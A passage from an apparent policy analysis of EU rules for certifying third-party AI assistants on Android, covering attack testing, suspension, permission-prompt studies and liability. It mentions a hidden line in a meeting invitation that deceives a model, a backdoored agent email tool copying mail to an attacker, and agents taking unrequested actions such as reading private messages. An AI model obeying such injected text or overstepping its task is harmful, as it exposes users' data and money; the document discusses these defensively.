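Critics answer that Google would be choosing its own competitors. While it delays a rival, people who want a fully capable assistant have to use Gemini. Google does know about attacks, but that is a better reason to make it give evidence to certifiers than to let it make the decision.

Bologa proposes testing every assistant on the meeting request used here. The tests would include a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. The results would show which safeguards worked, but only independent certifiers and the Commission would receive sensitive details. Google's own assistant would take the same tests wherever it had comparable abilities.

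The Android measures already require Google's services to meet the same eligibility conditions as rivals' services. Common tests would let outsiders check whether Google's services meet them. The tests would also make it harder for Google to set a standard that only its competitors fail, because if Gemini failed a test, Google would have to repair it or relax the standard for everyone.

Apple calls equal vetting a "false equivalence", because the platform owner audits its own components continuously and is responsible for the whole system. That may justify asking an unknown developer more questions about its servers and staff, but not exempting Gemini from the invitation test, because the hidden line can deceive a model regardless of who owns it.

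Even if all assistants face equal tests, Google could design those tests around the way Gemini works, and developers could train their assistants to withstand a familiar set of attacks. Certifiers would need to keep adding attacks that no developer had seen. They also have little existing work to build on. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that a European standard for securing AI, released in December 2025, doesn't yet address threats specific to agents.

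Independent certifiers may not be fully independent. Google will approve them, and developers will presumably pay them. Staff at several likely certifiers, including DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS, signed Google's post. The Commission could discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by comparing how often the assistants approved by each one later cause harm.

No certifier can foresee every later change. Lotfi and Karim describe an email tool for AI agents that behaved properly for 15 releases. Someone then added a single line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker.

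Someone therefore has to be able to suspend an assistant within hours, and Google is best placed to do it because it controls Android. Permanent exclusion is less urgent. A fair arrangement would let Google suspend access immediately but require it to restore access after a short period unless a body that Google hadn't appointed accepted the evidence against the assistant.

Suspension also has to reach the phone. In Racioppi's design, the software does not act if its information about withdrawn permissions is out of date. This protects someone whose phone has been offline, but it also interrupts legitimate assistants.

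### How well do permission prompts work?

Apple argues against relying on user consent by citing a survey in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The survey's results are less bleak than Apple's summary. Apple says that 78.2% of users agreed to share data that an agent wrongly said it needed, but that figure is a share of decisions, not of people. The 90% of participants who allowed too much did so on at least 15.4% of requests, not on all of them.

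People were also more careful with sensitive information. They withheld passport details 54% of the time, sometimes even when the task required them. But Wu and colleagues had asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them that the agent might request too much. People who are just booking a flight may be less cautious.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do while an agent is working. The 113 participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

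One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user for approval, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. People in the third group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people approved an unrequested action when asked.

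| Unrequested action | Approved every action themselves | AI model screened actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Prompts stopped most of the unrequested actions in the first group, but people still approved 40%, which is far too many for a phone's last line of defence. Rules made matters worse. After statistical adjustment, people who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who decided on each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the assistant was already working.

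The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask", and Yan added participants to that group after the random assignment had ended. The assistant also acted on its own initiative, not on an attacker's instructions. Participants had nothing real at stake, which may have made them more willing to approve.

Consent fatigue doesn't explain these results, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share. But the whole study took participants only about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after months of daily requests.

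Software could make some of these decisions instead. Wu and colleagues trained a system to predict what each person would allow, and it was right 85.1% of the time. An error in about one decision in seven might be acceptable for a music app, but not for bank records.

Existing products don't offer a good compromise between convenience and oversight. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the proposals fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt users often or to let an AI reviewer decide with little explanation.

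The evidence favours saving prompts for a few actions that are hard to undo and relying on tight default limits for everything else.

### Should users be able to bypass certification?

Letting users bypass certification limits Google's power over its rivals. If Google rejects an assistant unfairly or takes too long to assess it, people can still use that assistant. Volunteer projects that can't afford certification could also reach users, including some with disabilities whose needs the large companies have overlooked.

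Yan's results strengthen the case against a bypass. If people approve unwanted actions when nobody is pressuring them, a scammer on the phone should have little trouble talking them through one.

Android could let users install an assistant without a certificate and still keep its technical limits, such as controlling who receives the assistant's emails and asking the user before it sends money. Android could also impose a waiting period and, as it already does for the accessibility permission, block the bypass during a call with an unknown number. These steps would inconvenience honest users, and Google could make them more tiresome than safety requires. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the safeguards can withstand scammers. Those tests would also show how much of the inconvenience is necessary.

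### Who pays when an assistant causes a loss?

No single EU law covers compensation for harm caused by an AI assistant. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent". The Act regulates an assistant separately from the general-purpose model it runs on, so two companies may have different duties. It can lead to fines, but it doesn't give users a right to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws, depending on what they lost.

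| What the assistant does | Main route to compensation | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sends private messages to a stranger | A GDPR claim against the company responsible for the data | The user must prove damage, and a company that wasn't responsible doesn't pay |
| Deletes family photos | A product liability claim against the developer | The user must normally show that the assistant was defective |
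| Makes a bank transfer the user didn't approve | A refund from the bank under PSD2 | The bank may argue that the user authorised the assistant to pay |
| Buys the wrong non-refundable ticket | Contract law or national rules on negligence | The developer's terms may limit its liability, and national rules differ |

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defective assistant without having been careless. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce that liability if a security defect contributed to the damage. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

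But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the ticket, or a breach of privacy by itself. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The Android measures also don't seem to settle whether an independent body that carelessly approves a dangerous assistant is liable to users. The EU's top court faced a similar question about TÜV Rheinland, which had certified a manufacturer of faulty breast implants. It ruled in 2017 that national law determines when such a body is liable, so the answer for assistants could vary by country.

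Users who bypass certification keep some of their rights. Bologa points out that the provider still has duties under data protection law after a user taps "allow". But a court might reduce compensation for other losses if it found that the user had been careless.

Any claim also depends on evidence of what happened. A user may see only that the emails are gone, not whether Android, the assistant or another company's model caused it. The revised directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence they hold, but Lotfi and Karim note that activity logs for agents are neither standardised nor mandatory. Google could require a tamper-evident log for certification, but the log would record the user's life in detail and would need protection from theft.
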